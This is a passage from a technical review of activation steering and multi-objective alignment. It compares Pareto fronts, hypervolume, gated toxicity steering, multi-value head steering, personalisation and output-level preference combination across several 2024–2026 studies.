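- **No small step improves every target.** This is Pareto stationarity, and gradients can test it at a single activation. It doesn't rule out a better setting further away.
- **No setting in the family does better.** Testing this requires generating and scoring text at settings across the whole range.
- **No method does better.** A sweep of one method can't establish this. Comparisons with other methods can refute it, or make it more plausible by failing to refute it.

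Prompting is an obvious alternative to test the third claim against. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared steering methods with a prompt on two Gemma 2 models. Some methods beat the prompt on particular measures, but none dominated it once the comparison covered a broad range of side effects.

### Tracing and measuring a front

Researchers trace a front by varying the steering strengths, scoring the text at each setting and discarding the dominated results. The remaining results include those that no weighted sum selects. In models trained to balance helpfulness and harmlessness, *Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment* found that weighted sums missed parts of the front and that conflicting gradients caused fragmented behaviour. It also found that fixing only one of these problems was not enough.

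Suppose a sweep gives these scores, where higher is better:

| Setting | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 8 |
| Q | 5 | 6 |
| R | 8 | 3 |
| S | 4 | 5 |

Q dominates S, so the front consists of P, Q and R. Hypervolume summarises a front in one number. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) defines it as the volume of the region that the results dominate, bounded below by a reference point. With two targets, this is an area. If the reference point is (0, 0), the region is 8 high from 0 to 2, 6 high from 2 to 5, and 3 high from 5 to 8, so its area is 16 + 18 + 9 = 43. S adds nothing to this area, and removing Q would reduce it by 9.

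The reference point can decide which method wins. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), a study of multi-objective training, sets the reference point on each objective below the lowest score of any method compared, by a tenth of the range of scores. Suppose one method reaches only Q and another reaches only P and R. This rule puts the reference point at (1.4, 2.5), and the method with Q wins by 12.6 to 6.3. If a third method that scores (0, 0) is added, the reference point moves to (−0.8, −0.8), and the method with P and R wins by 47.4 to 39.4, although the first two methods' fronts have not changed.

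Plotting the whole front avoids this problem, but two fronts can cross, so the better method can depend on how much fluency a user is willing to lose. In tests on personality traits, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) found that its method beat the alternatives over almost the whole range of text quality. Linear-AcT did better only where the text had to be extremely fluent.

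A front is also partly due to luck, because picking the best of many noisy results favours settings that happened to score well. Raj took settings that had kept the loss of general ability within a limit and retested them on fresh questions. Only 37.5% of the nonzero settings stayed within a 1% limit, and 72.7% stayed within a 3% limit.

### How strength trades against helpfulness

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derived how a behaviour and general helpfulness should change with steering strength a. They measure behaviour by B, the probability of a desired answer minus the probability of an undesired one, and helpfulness by P, the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. Their theory makes three assumptions:

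- Steering moves the last layer's activation by a distance proportional to a.
- This movement favours every desired answer over every undesired one by at least a fixed margin per unit of distance.
- On unrelated questions, the movement changes the scores of the likely answers at random, without favouring the correct one.

If B₀ and P₀ are the unsteered values, the results are, in slightly simplified form:

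B ≥ tanh(k·a + arctanh B₀)

P ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)·(1 + c²a²/2))

The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is nearly linear around zero. The constant k depends on the margin, and c depends on the size of the random changes. The published theorem gives a k twice as large as its proof supports. When the steering strength is near zero, doubling it roughly doubles the gain in behaviour and quadruples the loss of helpfulness.

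For example, let B₀ = −0.5, P₀ = 0.6, k = 0.5 and c = 0.4, and treat both limits as exact:

| Strength | Behaviour, B | Probability of a correct answer, P |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.58 |
| 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.33 |

Raising the steering strength from 0 to 1 increases behaviour by 0.45 and lowers helpfulness by 0.02. Raising it from 2.5 to 5 increases behaviour by 0.36 but lowers helpfulness by 0.17. Under the theory, moderate strengths, below the point where the behaviour curve flattens, therefore give a better trade-off.

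Tests on two versions of Llama 2 13B matched the shape of these curves. A strength of 2.5 was enough to turn B from negative to positive for every behaviour, while accuracy on knowledge questions fell only moderately. The constants fit less well. Fitting the behaviour curves required k values of 0.5 to 3, whereas direct measurements of the activations suggested 0.1 to 0.4.

The second formula gives only an upper limit on helpfulness. It proves that strong steering must reduce helpfulness, but it doesn't prove that weak steering preserves it. The evidence for that comes from the experiments.

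More importantly for several targets, the third assumption excludes direct conflict between them. If target A's vector lowers target B, the loss on B is proportional to the steering strength a from the start, so there is no range of low strengths where A improves with almost no loss on B. Targets that don't conflict still add to the same loss of general ability. If K vectors of equal strength have perpendicular effects at the last layer, the predicted loss for small edits is K times that of one vector.

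### A better front for toxicity

The clearest measured improvement in a steering front comes from Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*. Their method, DSAS, adds a gate to an existing steering method:

h' = (1 − g)·h + g·T(h)

Here T(h) is the activation after ordinary steering, and g is a probe's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how toxic the current token's context is. The probe needs only 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. Unlike MAT-Steer, DSAS can use existing vectors.

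The researchers varied the steering strength from 0 to 10 on three models and measured toxicity, general knowledge, and perplexity on Wikipedia text. At any given level of toxicity, gated steering preserved more of the model's ability than uniform steering. At a strength of 1, gated steering left slightly more toxicity, but its strength could be raised further before the model deteriorated. A comparison at equal strength would have missed this advantage.

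They also compared the lowest toxicity each method could reach if perplexity rose by at most 5% and general knowledge fell by at most 3%. Each pair gives toxicity in percent without the gate, then with it. LinEAS learns to rescale and shift each coordinate of the activation.

| Model | Unsteered | Mean-difference vector | Inference-time intervention | LinEAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 25.5 | 13.7, 8.6 | 16.5, 11.8 | 9.8, 4.0 |
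| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5 | 4.5, 3.5 | 7.0, 3.2 | 6.5, 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.4 | 14.2, 9.8 | 18.8, 13.8 | 15.6, 12.8 |

The gate helped in all nine cases. AlphaSteer, which also adapts its steering to the input, reached 11.4%, 6.9% and 16.3%. The best gated method beat AlphaSteer on every model, although gated inference-time intervention narrowly lost to it on the smallest model.

Adding a gate enlarges the set of possible edits, so the best settings without a gate were Pareto-optimal only within the smaller set. These fronts plot one behaviour against general ability, so they don't show whether separate gates would reconcile two requested values.

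### Six values in the attention heads

*Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) steered toward several values at once: harmlessness, honesty, helpfulness, complexity, verbosity and coherence. For each value, the researchers trained a probe on every attention head and selected the 15% of heads with the most accurate probes. Suppressing the honesty heads of Llama 3.1 8B cut its honesty score from 0.61 to 0.14, while suppressing random heads cut it to 0.41. The heads selected for different values overlapped, so suppressing those for harmlessness, helpfulness or honesty also affected the other two.

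They added mean-difference vectors at these heads, using a weighted sum where a head served several values. With equal weights for all six values, most scores rose, but at least one value fell in three of the six combinations of model and dataset. Harmlessness fell by 6 and 4 points on two datasets with Qwen3 8B, and helpfulness fell by 4 points on one dataset with Llama 3.1 8B. Many of these changes may be noise. The paper reports 200 questions per dataset, but every score for Llama and Qwen is a multiple of 0.02, which suggests that each score is based on 50 answers.

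They then compared their method with two training methods: MODPO, which extends DPO to several objectives, and a multi-objective form of paired fine-tuning. On two smaller models, steering raised harmlessness, honesty and helpfulness by 5 to 7 points each, while the trained models stayed within 3 points of the originals. But the researchers limited both training methods to a single adaptation step, so the result shows that steering beats very brief training but not how it compares with training run to completion.

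Ma and colleagues also state, as a corollary of a theorem, that their family of edits lies "on or near the Pareto frontier". The theorem shows that a small combined edit improves all the values if they barely interfere with each other. This means only that the steered model is better than the unsteered one, which is much weaker than Pareto optimality. By the same approximation, a slightly stronger edit would improve every value again. A different edit of the same size might also do better, but the theorem doesn't cover that comparison.

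### Users who want different things

People disagree about how blunt or cautious an answer should be. *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, a bachelor's thesis by Diaconescu (2026), steers Llama 3.1 8B using PRISM, a dataset of ratings from people with differing views. The aim is to match the toxicity of the answers people preferred, which isn't always the lowest possible. The thesis compares one vector for everybody with personal vectors, each a weighted sum of four directions: toxicity, identity attacks, profanity and threats. The weights come either from the toxicity of answers a user disliked or from a model fitted to users' choices.

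The main results, where lower is better on both measures, are:

| Setting | Toxicity error | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.0202 | 8.76 |
| Shared vector, strength 0.3 | 0.0148 | 7.81 |
| Shared vector, strength 0.6 | 0.0164 | 9.18 |
| Personal, from disliked answers | 0.0169 | 6.52 |
| Personal, from choices, strength 7.5 | 0.0168 | 7.04 |
| Personal, from choices, strength 10 | 0.0158 | 8.34 |

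Three settings are undominated: the shared vector at 0.3, the vectors from disliked answers, and the vectors from choices at 7.5. However, only the shared vector at 0.6 showed a statistically significant improvement after correction for multiple tests, and the same vector at 0.3 dominates it. The improvement at 0.3 was larger on average but too variable to be significant. The errors for the shared vector also match those from a sweep on 100 prompts, while the personal vectors used 200. The position of the front is therefore uncertain.

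There is one clear boundary. At strength 2, the shared vector raised perplexity to 48,581 and the text collapsed into repetition.

Diaconescu describes the target of the toxicity error as a single population standard, so the error doesn't measure whether each user got what they wanted. A second test measured how often steering shifted the model's probabilities toward the answer each user had preferred. This happened in 59.9% of cases with weights from disliked answers, 55.3% with weights from choices, and 54.3% with the shared vector. With a standard error of about 3.6 points, these figures don't establish that personal vectors work better.

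### Combining objectives at the output

A model's output probabilities offer another place to combine targets. *MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that runs the model several times for each token, once with each preference in the prompt and once with all of them. It then multiplies the resulting probabilities:

p(token) ∝ p(token | all preferences) · Π p(token | preference k)^wₖ

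The exponent wₖ is the weight of preference k. MATO also keeps a running total Rₖ of how much more likely preference k has made the text so far, measured in log-probability. Before each token, it updates the weights from the user's initial choice wₖ⁰:

wₖ ∝ wₖ⁰ · exp(−Rₖ/τ)

A preference that has had little influence gains weight. For example, if two preferences start with equal weights and have running totals of 2 and 1, their new weights at τ = 1 are 0.27 and 0.73. A larger τ keeps the weights closer to the user's choice. A further optimisation step then strengthens the combined preference signal.

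Changing the weights on helpfulness and humour in steps of 0.2 traced a Pareto front between the two on Qwen3 8B. MATO's front was substantially better than those of the other methods that need no training. Putting the weights in a prompt gave high scores but poor control over the balance between the two targets. Models trained for different weights gave smooth, well-spaced fronts, but their scores were generally lower.

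In a larger test, each question came with four preferences, and GPT-4o scored how well the response met each one from 1 to 5. On Llama 3.1 8B, the lowest-scoring preference averaged 2.04 with no preferences in the prompt, 2.96 with all of them in the prompt, and 3.22 with MATO. Prompting alone therefore accounted for most of the improvement. MATO took 0.16 seconds per token, and a single trained model took 0.05.

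With activation steering, the effects of different objectives on the current token can interact in later layers. Combining the objectives at the output avoids this because no layers remain, though the chosen token still affects everything that follows. None of the methods in MATO's comparison edits activations, so its results don't show whether combining at the output or steering activations gives the better Pareto front.

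### Predicting conflict before training

Tracing a front is expensive, and pointless if the targets don't compete. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tested whether two cheap measurements could show this before training with MODPO. The conflict rate is the share of answer pairs in which the two objectives favour different answers. The correlation shows whether the starting model's more helpful answers also score higher on the other objective. They trained models at several weights and counted how often both objectives improved:

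| Helpfulness paired with | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.98 | 3% | All |
| Coherence | 0.91 | 7% | All |
| Complexity | 0.10 | 20% | Two of five |
| Verbosity | −0.16 | 23% | One |
| Conciseness | 0.16 | 77% | None |
| Honesty | 0.85 | 18% | None |
| Instruction following | 0.88 | 16% | None |
| Truthfulness | 0.81 | 19% | None |

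The first five rows use HelpSteer, which has human ratings, and the measurements predicted their results fairly well. The last three use UltraFeedback, which has GPT-4 ratings. Their high correlations suggested that both objectives would improve, but they never did.

Length and repetition explain at least part of this failure. Some UltraFeedback models wrote answers averaging about 970 words, and over 95% of their answers repeated a four-word sequence. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated new answers from the same models with a control on repetition, the answers were less than half as long on average. Both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15 on UltraFeedback and barely changed on HelpSteer. The control also changed the wording and content, so the experiment doesn't show whether the scores rose because the answers were better or because a scoring model penalizes repetition.

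The study trained one model per weight and didn't test steering, but its correlation is easy to compute for steering too, by scoring a sample of unsteered answers on both targets. The warning about length also applies to steering. In Ong and colleagues' survey, answer length accounted for much of the variation in steering's side effects, so a front between two targets may partly reflect differences in answer length.

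### Choosing a point on the front

Pareto optimality rules out S in the earlier example but doesn't choose among P, Q and R. Requiring a score of at least 7 on target 2 selects P, maximising the lower of the two scores selects Q, and a weighted sum with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 selects R. Each rule reflects a judgement about how much one target matters compared with the other.

Different people make that judgement in different studies. In the DSAS comparison, the researchers set the limits on lost ability. Ma and colleagues weighted six values equally, so verbosity counted as much as harmlessness. MATO lets the user set the initial weights, but its updates then change them. In Diaconescu's thesis, the weights come from users' past ratings and choices, not from asking users directly how they wanted the targets balanced.

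Tsoi and Dönmez argue that the people affected should decide which trade-offs a system offers, and that a control is useful only where the objectives conflict. If one target is safety, a user who can choose freely could set its weight to zero. Diaconescu asks who has the authority to limit that choice. A developer could enforce a minimum level of safety and let users choose among the trade-offs that meet it, but someone would still have to choose the minimum.
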